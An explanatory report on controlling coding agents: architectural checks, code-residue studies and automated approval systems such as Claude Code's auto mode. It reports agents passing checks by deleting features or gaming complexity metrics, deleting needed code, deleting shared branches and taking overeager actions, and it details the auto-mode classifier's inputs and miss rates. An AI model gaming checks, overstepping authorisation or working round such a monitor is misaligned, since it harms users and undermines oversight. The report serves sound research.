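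Ordinary tests rarely look for such violations. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found almost no relation between whether agents' patches passed the tests and whether they respected the project's design constraints. Human teams seldom check whether their code still follows the intended architecture, let alone automate the check, according to a study of 395 developers cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). One team at OpenAI built a whole product around automated checks of this kind.

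### A product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that began in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any code. Codex wrote the application, its tests, the documentation and the internal tools, including the first AGENTS.md. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and some outsiders were testing it.

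Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But in Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he says that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what capability it lacked and had Codex build it. This is essentially the method that Zhong and Zhu propose, applied to a whole product.

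### How the boundary check works

The team divided the application into business domains, such as app settings, and gave each domain the same layers in a fixed order:

Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI

Lopopolo doesn't define the layers, but their names are conventional. Types describes the form of the data, Config holds settings, and Repo reads and writes stored data. Service applies the business rules, Runtime runs the program, and UI is what the user sees. Dependencies may run in only one direction along this list, which usually means that a layer may use earlier layers but never later ones. The team also permits dependencies only between certain pairs of layers, so a layer can't necessarily use every layer before it.

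Every domain needs some of the same services, such as login and usage measurement. Under the rules, domains may reach these services only through a single interface called Providers. If login changes, the team has one connection to update instead of one in every domain.

Linters and structural tests, which Codex also wrote, enforce the rules. Suppose the shop adopts the same layers and lets UI use Service but not Repo. While correcting the estimate on the basket page, the agent adds this line to the file `basket/ui/estimate.ts`:

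```
import { readShippingFee } from "../repo/fees";
```

A structural test lists the imports in every file and uses the folder names to assign each file to a layer. Here a UI file imports a Repo file. The test looks for that pair in the list of permitted dependencies, doesn't find it, and fails with this message:

```
basket/ui/estimate.ts imports from the Repo layer.
Pages must not read stored prices directly.
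Use getShippingFee() from basket/service/pricing.
If it lacks something you need, extend it there.
```

The agent receives the message as tool output and imports the pricing function instead. It reruns the test, which now passes, so the developer doesn't have to see the mistake.

The last two lines of the message are important because they show the agent what to put in place of the forbidden import. A bare "forbidden import" would only identify what to remove, so OpenAI's team wrote repair instructions into its error messages. A failed check also helps by repeating the rule when the agent needs it, even late in a long session, as AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Lopopolo points out.

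The team also used linters to enforce what it calls taste, including naming conventions, the format of log messages and a maximum file length. It let Codex choose how to satisfy many of the rules. For example, code must check the form of data where it enters the program, but the team did not prescribe a library for this.

The structure is elaborate for seven people. It has 750 separate packages according to the talk summary, and about 500 according to Lopopolo in the interview. He argues that companies usually postpone such an architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early. An agent can work on one package without reading much of the rest, and several agents are less likely to change the same code at once.

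### Other jobs that moved into tools

The team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md. The file left less room in the agent's context for the task and soon contained outdated rules, so the engineers cut it to about 100 lines that point to other documents. Linters now check that these documents are properly structured and linked, and a recurring agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. Tools therefore do some of the upkeep that context files need, although Lopopolo does not report how often the agent misses an outdated rule.

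To help Codex interpret failures, the team let it start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through browser tools, and search its logs and performance data. Codex can reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, and record a second video of the fix. Engineers can also set measurable goals, such as a startup time below 800 milliseconds. Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

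Agents do most of the review as well. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve. Human review of pull requests is optional, and Lopopolo says in the interview that most of it now happens after merging. At first, the agent that wrote the code tried to act on every review comment and sometimes never finished. The team told the reviewing agents to favour merging and raise only serious problems, and allowed the coding agent to postpone or reject comments.

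Clean-up took longer to automate. Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up the results, and they still couldn't keep up with the agents. They then wrote "golden principles" for the agents to follow. For example, agents must use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and they must not guess the structure of data.

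Background tasks now scan the code regularly for departures from these principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open small pull requests with repairs. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), based on another interview with him, adds that people approve or reject the proposals and that the next run takes their decisions into account. The talk summary describes the weekly clean-up day as time for turning repeated review complaints into documents and checks, so those Fridays probably helped build the automated system that replaced them.

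### What people kept

Engineers still decide what to work on, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the outcome. Codex can take a feature from a single prompt to a merged change, but it is supposed to ask a person when a decision requires judgement. A person also has to start each release and approve a smoke test, a brief trial of the main functions, before users get the new version.

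In the interview, Lopopolo says he spends most of his steering time on new products with no existing screens to build on, and on the hardest code reorganisations. He interrupts the agents most during those reorganisations.

The engineers also know their own code less well. Lopopolo has often lost track of its state, and once found that somebody had replaced the software connecting Codex to the application's interface while he was using it. Some of the effort that went into reading code now goes into keeping up with changes, which team members have to explain to one another in a 45-minute meeting every day.

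### Böckeler's classification

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, classifies such tools in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). She calls controls that steer an agent before it acts "guides", and controls that examine its work afterwards "sensors". Either kind can be computational, meaning that an ordinary program gives a repeatable answer, or inferential, meaning that a language model makes a judgement.

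| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide, before the agent acts | A script that sets up a new project; a tool for standard code changes | AGENTS.md; skills that explain conventions |
| Sensor, after the agent acts | Linters; type checkers; structural tests | Code review by another model |

OpenAI's boundary check is a computational sensor, and the repair instructions in its error messages guide the agent's next attempt. Böckeler argues that a team needs both guides to keep the agent from repeating mistakes and sensors to find out whether the rules worked.

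She also compared these controls with the failures she had seen in coding agents. Computational sensors reliably catch structural problems such as duplicate code and forbidden dependencies. Models can catch some problems of meaning, such as two differently written functions that do the same job, but they cost more and are less reliable. Neither kind reliably catches misunderstood instructions, wrong diagnoses or unnecessary features. Misunderstood instructions and wrong diagnoses were common in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied.

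### Gaps in OpenAI's account

In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026), published six days after Lopopolo's article, Böckeler praises the team's tools but finds no verification that the product does what it should. She also struggled to picture some of the rules without concrete examples, and points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code.

Her first criticism is a little too strong, because Lopopolo does describe Codex operating the application and recording videos of its fixes. But an agent that checks its own work can only check it against what it thinks the user wanted, and the article gives no figures for bugs that reached users.

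Lopopolo partly fills this gap in the Latent Space interview, which does not mention Böckeler, by describing the smoke test that a person must approve. According to the talk summary, agents were weak at testing finished versions at first because they lacked the tools and instructions to download and inspect them.

Other features of the project limit how far its results apply:

- *The codebase was new.* Lopopolo warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment. Böckeler compares adding such a harness to an old codebase with running a code checker there for the first time and drowning in alerts.
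- *There was no comparison group.* The tenfold saving is the team's own estimate, and nobody built the same product by hand or with fewer checks. Lines and pull requests measure output, not value.
- *The models changed.* The rate rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day to between 5 and 10 in January 2026, after the team adopted GPT-5.2 and with no other work on the repository. Tessl reports a later figure of 70 with GPT-5.5, but gives both 3.5 and 70 as weekly rates, so the size of that rise is unclear.
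- *Few checks blocked a merge.* The team often reran flaky tests instead of holding up a change. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less code, but that here corrections were cheap and waiting was expensive.

Letting Codex merge changes is less risky than it sounds, because it waits for the automated checks to pass first. The product is also a desktop application that the team releases in versions, so a bad merge doesn't reach users immediately. Under the same policy, an online shop that publishes every merged change could charge customers the wrong fee within minutes.

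Lopopolo says the team does not know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years. OpenAI is unusually well placed to find out because its team has a statement of the intended architecture that programs can read. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) explains that measuring architectural erosion properly requires such a statement, which researchers lack for most open-source projects. However, OpenAI's account doesn't report how often agents break the rules or whether violations are becoming rarer.

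### Rules as text and rules as checks

Strong models can follow architectural rules from text alone, at least in a small new program. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a task manager from the same architecture, written in five formats. One rule barred the program's services from calling each other directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke none of the automatically checked rules when they were written as ordinary prose. Format mattered more for weaker models, whose average quality scores differed by up to 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. But Canedo ran only three trials of each combination of model and format, and the agents had no existing code that could mislead them.

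Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, kept a program's required functions fixed while adding structural requirements. Canedo reports that the models' performance fell by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks and seven models. A program with more requirements is harder to write however they are delivered, so this result doesn't show that text is the wrong way to give the rules.

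*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents' commits in real repositories followed explicit instructions in context files. Agents followed them more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. A team therefore can't assume that an agent that follows most of its context file will also follow the boundary rule.

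*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compared written instructions with enforcement more directly. Its system turns an instruction file into programs that inspect code, block forbidden commands and search the network of imports for forbidden dependencies. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, agents complied with 67.0% of constraints when they had only the text, 50.3% when a model reviewed the work against the rules, and 88.3% with the executable checks. They solved the tasks about as well with the checks as without them. The compliance percentages also cover rules about commands and coding style, so they do not measure compliance with architectural rules alone.

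Some of those rules can't become simple checks. Microsoft's editor VS Code, for example, forbids one component from using another's storage keys just to change the other component. An import list doesn't show whether code does this, so ContextCov uses a model to check and issues a warning instead of blocking the change.

### When an agent deletes the feature

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested what happens after a checker finds a violation. The study planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Claude Code then worked on each one five times alone and five times with findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. Nine of the pull requests broke an architectural rule, such as a ban on an import or a requirement that a new command come with a test:

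| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 45 runs | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

These counts don't require the repaired code to compile. If only repairs that compiled and kept the feature count as successes, the findings raised Fable's success rate across all 25 pull requests from 45% to 93% and Haiku's from 26% to 69%.

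When working alone, Fable did worse than Sonnet mainly because in 24 of its 45 runs it got rid of the violation by deleting the new feature. The checker normally reports such deletions. With that report on, Fable never deleted the feature and Sonnet did so in 2 runs. When Wynter switched it off, Fable deleted the feature in 17 of 125 runs and Sonnet in 29. The shop's agent could similarly pass the structural test by deleting the shipping estimate from the basket page, so the shop would also need a test that the estimate is still there.

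Even the deletion report missed some deletions. In two Python pull requests, some agents kept the file but deleted the function that broke the layering rule, along with the validation it performed. A checker can also make an agent less thorough. One defect had broken four function calls, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired only that call, although it had fixed the whole problem every time without the checker.

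Wynter's company sells the checker, and the study team had configured it with the same types of rule that the team planted. The agents working alone generally had to discover the rules for themselves, so the experiment compares finding a violation with being shown one, rather than a written rule with an enforced one. Also, only the agents with the checker could have a second session. Still, the results support OpenAI's practice of putting the location and the remedy in the error message.

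Someone still has to supply the rules. Nine free code checkers with their standard settings together found only 8 of the 31 defects, mostly because nobody had configured them to check for what each project forbids. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026), which describes a repair system with a similar checker, notes that which dependencies are permitted depends on the intended design. A program can test whether code keeps to the permitted dependencies, but not whether they were the right choice.

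### What an import rule misses

Böckeler tried boundary checks on her own application, an internal dashboard that she had agents rebuild from scratch. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), she reports that the agent broke the new import rules a few times and corrected itself after reading the error messages. The rules also helped it tidy a folder structure that had become haphazard. She had to add a rule that every new file belong to one of the existing folders, because the agent could otherwise create a folder that no rule covered.

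The messages seemed to matter here as well. Böckeler let the agent raise some limits, such as maximum function complexity, if it judged that changing the code was unnecessary. It often raised the complexity limit, the only one for which she had forgotten to write guidance, but it suggested good improvements when she pressed it.

Import rules did not detect the application's most serious design problems, because every file used only the files it was allowed to use. One small change to how users choose a date range had required edits to more than 40 files. Böckeler had Claude Opus 4.7 review the design using detailed instructions from a software design expert, and the model found that so many edits were needed because the same parameters were repeated at every level of the program. It also found three nearly identical sections of server code, and login code in a part of the program where nobody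 would look for it. A second review found a problem that the first had missed.

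## Cleaning up residue: studies of code after many agent changes

The nearly identical sections of server code that Böckeler found broke no import rule, and ordinary tests would not have revealed them. Much residue goes undetected in the same way. In the shop example, the agent left a copy of the fee function and a script that prints shipping fees. No page calls the copy and no test runs the script, so every test gives the same result with or without them. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a tool that shortens agents' patches, defines slop as edits that one can remove while the patch still passes its tests.

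That definition doesn't cover code that does necessary work badly. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program called forge, then extended it seven times to meet new sets of requirements. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options, while the last used its own code to read seven options, with two near-identical branches for each. Testing the program's output can't reveal this difference in design, but a maintainer who wants to change how options work may have to make the same edit in 14 places.

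### What a program can detect

| Residue | Example | What a program can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A second copy of the fee function | Two passages are identical; a function never uses one of its variables | Nothing outside the repository calls the function |
| Tests | A test that now accepts any fee | A change deleted or loosened a check | The old check was right |
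| Documents | A note that describes the old shipping rule | A link points to a missing file | The text is still true |
| Dependencies | A library that the agent tried and abandoned | No file imports the library by name | The program doesn't load it some other way |
| Files | A script that prints fees | The agent created the file in this session | No colleague has started using it |
| Running processes | A test server that the agent never stopped | The process is running, and which session started it | Nobody else is connected to it or about to be |

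A tool can determine with certainty what the source text contains and what the logs record, but not whether code is used or what it was intended for. In Python, a tool often can't even establish that nothing calls a function, because a program can construct the function's name while it runs.

### Agents that extend their own code

Most benchmarks can't show residue building up, because the agent makes one change to code that people wrote. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 36 programs from scratch and extend them as new requirements arrived, in 196 rounds altogether. One program, a tool for searching source code, handles only Python at first, and later rounds add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. In each round the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

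The researchers measured verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They based their complexity measure on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. Each decision in the code, such as an "if", adds one to the count.

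weight of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and five with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67, which is about the average for agents in the study. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python repositories at commits sampled from their histories.

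| | Agents | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of cases | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% of cases | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Human projects also tend to get more verbose, but more slowly. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because one agent round can add a major feature to a small new program, while a sampled commit may barely change a mature one. The agents were also told only to satisfy the specification, with no mention of quality.

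The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, has since added newer models. By late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting had a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average, but an erosion of 0.56. At medium effort, its scores were 0.23 and 0.70. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.24 for verbosity and 0.47 for erosion. So the newest models write much less redundant code but still tend to concentrate logic in a few large functions. The leaderboard gives only averages, which don't show whether the newer models' code also deteriorates more slowly. Astra had the best strict score, satisfying all requirements to date in 16.3% of rounds.

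### Residue in real projects

Before most of these models existed, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated adoption by each project's first Cursor configuration file and compared the changes that followed with those over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. This design removes trends that affect both groups, though adopters may still have differed in ways they couldn't measure.

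Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Automatic code warnings rose by an average of 30% and total complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. Duplicated code rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant.

Larger programs have more warnings and complexity. Once growth in the codebase was accounted for, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the overall increase in warnings and complexity therefore came from the amount of code rather than its quality, though maintainers still have to deal with it.

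Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual problems instead. They found 302,579 commits whose records name one of five AI tools, and ran code checkers on the files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, 484,366 in total. Nearly nine in ten of these problems were "code smells" such as unused variables or code that silently ignores errors. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

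Of the problems the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21% for problems less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers and agents remove most problems early and rarely return to the rest, although the older and younger groups came from different commits. The researchers made no comparison with human commits, and they counted a problem as resolved if someone deleted the whole file. They checked 99 of the problems by hand and judged 86% genuine.

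### Telling agents to simplify

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts that ask for better code. One lists bad habits to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting and needless checks, and the other also tells the agent to plan first. The list of bad habits had the larger effect:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, list of habits | Rounds passed, plain prompt | Rounds passed, list of habits |
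|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With this prompt, two of the three models averaged less erosion than the human projects, so part of the gap between agents and people comes from what the agents were asked to do. But quality mostly started higher and then declined at a similar rate. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of habits ended with better code than it started with. The two prompts raised costs by an average of 12%.

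*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested giving agents measurements of their code while they worked. Whenever an agent changed code, a program listed the changed functions with complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same instructions equally often, but without the measurements.

On 35 of the *SlopCodeBench* problems, code written with the reports had almost none of the erosion that remained in the control group. GPT-6 Luna's erosion fell from 0.70 to almost zero. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 in every round, so quality held by this measure. OpenAI's recurring clean-up agents similarly check the code repeatedly instead of relying on instructions given once. The reports had far less effect on existing projects, where people had written most of the code.

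However, an agent can lower a program's erosion score without simplifying the program. A function with 20 decisions has a complexity of 21. If the agent splits it into four functions with five decisions each, each function has a complexity of 6 and erosion falls to zero, but the program still makes 20 decisions. To see how much of the improvement came from splitting, Chapados and colleagues merged functions used in only one place back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained.

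Some of the simplification was real, because the total number of branches fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models. Small, well-named functions can also be easier to read. But Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to avoid trivial wrappers and "a ton of helper methods", both of which a strict complexity limit encourages. Chapados and colleagues also tested reports on lines that the agent's own tests had missed, and on *SlopCodeBench* these raised erosion for three models. Giving agents one metric to improve is likely to have side effects on others.

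Larger reorganisations are harder to automate than splitting a function. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) points out that real reorganisations often require coordinated changes across dozens of files, which agents struggle to sustain. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) gives examples of agents making names clearer and more consistent, with little effect on structure.

### Complexity scores and maintainers

Maintainers want to know whether the next change will be harder, and erosion is a poor guide to that. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures with the result of the following round:

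| Measure of the current code | Correlation with passing the next round | Correlation with the next round's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Number of lines | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Line count predicted both better than erosion did. This is partly expected, because an agent has to read more of a longer program, and later rounds are longer and often harder. But erosion was almost no use for predicting whether the next extension would work.

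In the feedback experiment, too, removing nearly all erosion had no detectable effect on hidden-test results for any model. On *SlopCodeBench*, the combined reports on complexity and test coverage changed the share of tests passed by an average of −1.7 points, with a plausible range from −3.6 to +0.1. Chapados and colleagues plausibly expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, but nobody has tested this, and current benchmarks don't include programs that large.

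The best evidence that such scores matter comes from He and colleagues. Across all their projects, increases in complexity and warnings led to fewer new lines of code in the following month. They report that doubling complexity reduces new lines by 64.5% and doubling warnings by 50.3%, but their coefficients imply decreases of about 39% and 33%. The published figures leave out a minus sign. For complexity, they used 2 to the power 0.718, which is 1.645, instead of 2 to the power −0.718, which is 0.608. The effect is still large, but whether it is bad depends on why people added less code, since a maintainer may welcome a month with few new lines.

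Good projects can also score badly. The scientific library SciPy has an erosion score of 0.44, well above the human average. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity score of 0.45, about the same as the average agent's program, because it keeps separate code for each family of models. A clean-up agent that merged the duplicated code would improve the score but undo a design choice.

None of these studies measured how long a person needs to understand or change the code. Until someone does, teams can use complexity scores to choose which code to look at, but they have little reason to require agents to meet a particular score.

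### Deleting code and shared resources

Cleaning up code often means removing something, not just simplifying it, and another part of the program might need what is removed. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this safely in 34 popular Python projects. They took code that developers had deleted, put it back into the current version, and chose 200 cases in which it made working tests fail. The agents had to find and remove this code, which averaged 257 lines in 16 files, without damaging anything else.

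GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, got all the tests to pass in 23% of cases. It removed an average of 76% of the obsolete lines, but usually missed some or broke something else. In one case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method and wrote a new one to support it.

Agents also removed much less when nobody asked them to clean up. On 40 of the tasks, Yuan and colleagues asked three models only to repair the software. GPT-6.1 Sol then removed 37% of the obsolete lines instead of 70%, while the share of failing test files it repaired fell only from 67% to 60%. The other two models showed the same pattern. An agent fixing a bug may therefore work around old code and leave it there, so people have to ask for clean-up explicitly.

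Every model also broke something that had worked, and this happened in 115 of the 791 runs where it was possible. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also repaired another part of the program, so its work could look like progress. Kimi K3, for example, deleted a method that the current program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone. That test passed, but an existing test of the program's behaviour failed because it called the missing method.

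Unusually, the benchmark's residue breaks tests, which gives an agent a reason to look for it. The shop's unused fee function, by contrast, breaks nothing. Existing tests can protect the code they use, but they can't show that other code is unnecessary. By the definition in *TRIM*, correct code for the coupon case would count as slop if the shop had no test for coupons.

Whether something is safe to remove depends as much on who owns it as on whether it is used. If the log shows that the agent created the fee-printing script an hour ago and nothing refers to it, a tool can delete the script at little risk. The tool can also stop a test server that the agent started, if nobody else has connected to it. But a search of the repository can't show whether a colleague is using the test database, or whether another company's software calls a function in a shared library. Git can restore a deleted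 file only if someone has committed it.

A cautious clean-up tool would therefore record what the agent creates during a session and remove only those things, after checking that nobody else has started using them. For anything older or shared, it can collect evidence and propose a deletion, but the owner has to agree. An instruction such as "clean up the old branches" doesn't establish who owns each branch. An agent at Anthropic once misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server.

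## Approving risky actions: Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review

An agent that asks before it acts has to interrupt somebody. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent waits until the developer allows the action once, refuses it, or tells Claude Code to stop asking about that kind of command.

A day's work can produce dozens or hundreds of these prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. The shop's developer might allow fifteen test runs and package installations in one morning before the command that deletes a database appears in the same box with the same buttons. After so many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Prompts also take time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that people can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission.

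### What a 93% approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. This doesn't prove that people click without reading, because careful and careless users can have nearly the same approval rate. If five of 1,000 prompts were for dangerous commands, a developer who read every prompt and refused only those five would approve 99.5%, while one who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. The approval rate also doesn't measure the share of dangerous actions that people stop, which matters more.

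Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%, which has the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't explain why it differs from 93%, and acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So people do push back on some requests, but a plan for a whole task also gives them more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests.

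The same announcement reports a study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to code in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

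Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of fatigue, although testers who click without reading may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live database might do better. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant questions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

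People did much better in a different setting. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of the seven. The session was short and described each action in plain language, which may have helped. But some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how well people spot dangerous actions.

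Yan also tested whether people could avoid the prompts by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still led to prompts. The group blocked only 40% of the overreach, and people had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead when prompted.

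Many developers remove the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and earlier data showed that automatic approval becomes more common with experience. Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not.

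Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise that a tool learning from a developer's past approvals should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. The 18 practitioners they interviewed and 115 they surveyed based permission decisions on an action's risk and scope, its fit with the task, and the environment in which the agent was running. For example, a developer who allows a deletion on her own machine may not want to allow it on a server.

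### Sandboxes in place of questions

A sandbox makes most questions unnecessary by limiting the damage an action can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, which typically confines the agent to the current project and blocks network access by default. The shop's agent would have to ask before connecting to a database on another machine.

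With a sandbox, nobody has to judge what the agent intends. The operating system blocks any attempt to write a file outside the permitted folders, whatever the reason. But the same limits also block useful work, such as downloading a library, so somebody has to keep adding exceptions. For this reason, Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's administrators manage the exceptions. Codex can reach websites that engineers are expected to need, cannot reach certain others, and must get approval for unfamiliar ones. Some harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, can run outside the sandbox without approval. Administrators can set requirements that developers cannot override.

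A sandbox still leaves some actions to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Some users respond by switching the sandbox off. Others write very broad exceptions, and a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost any Python program.

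### How auto mode decides

Auto mode gives the remaining decisions to a classifier, a second language model that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic introduced it as an option, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan. Actions fall into three tiers:

1. *Safe tools and the user's own rules.* Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so Claude Code generally allows it. Users can add rules for other actions, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
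2. *Edits inside the project.* Claude Code allows most of these without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. *Everything else.* Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere generally go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It leaves out tool output because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate program scans tool output for such instructions and warns the agent when it finds any.

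Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Current versions also give the classifier the project's CLAUDE.md file. Before some destructive commands, Claude Code checks whether the project contains unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier.

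In Claude Code's auto mode, review has two stages. First, a model gives a quick one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the slower reasoning.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. This limits how long an agent can keep trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and lets the person approve an action the classifier was wrong to block.

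### Forty needless blocks and nine misses

Before release, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions (false positives) and how often it let dangerous ones through (false negatives).

| Test | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
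| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 real actions were harmless, the filter alone would have blocked 850 of them and the full system about 40. The reasoning stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so misses among the 52 overeager actions rise from three or four to about nine.

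Anthropic measured the miss rate on only 52 actions and gives no margin of error. If these actions were a random sample, a standard calculation (the Wilson interval) would put the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. However, the sample was not random. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Its engineers also used this set to tune the filter, so the filter could do worse on new cases.

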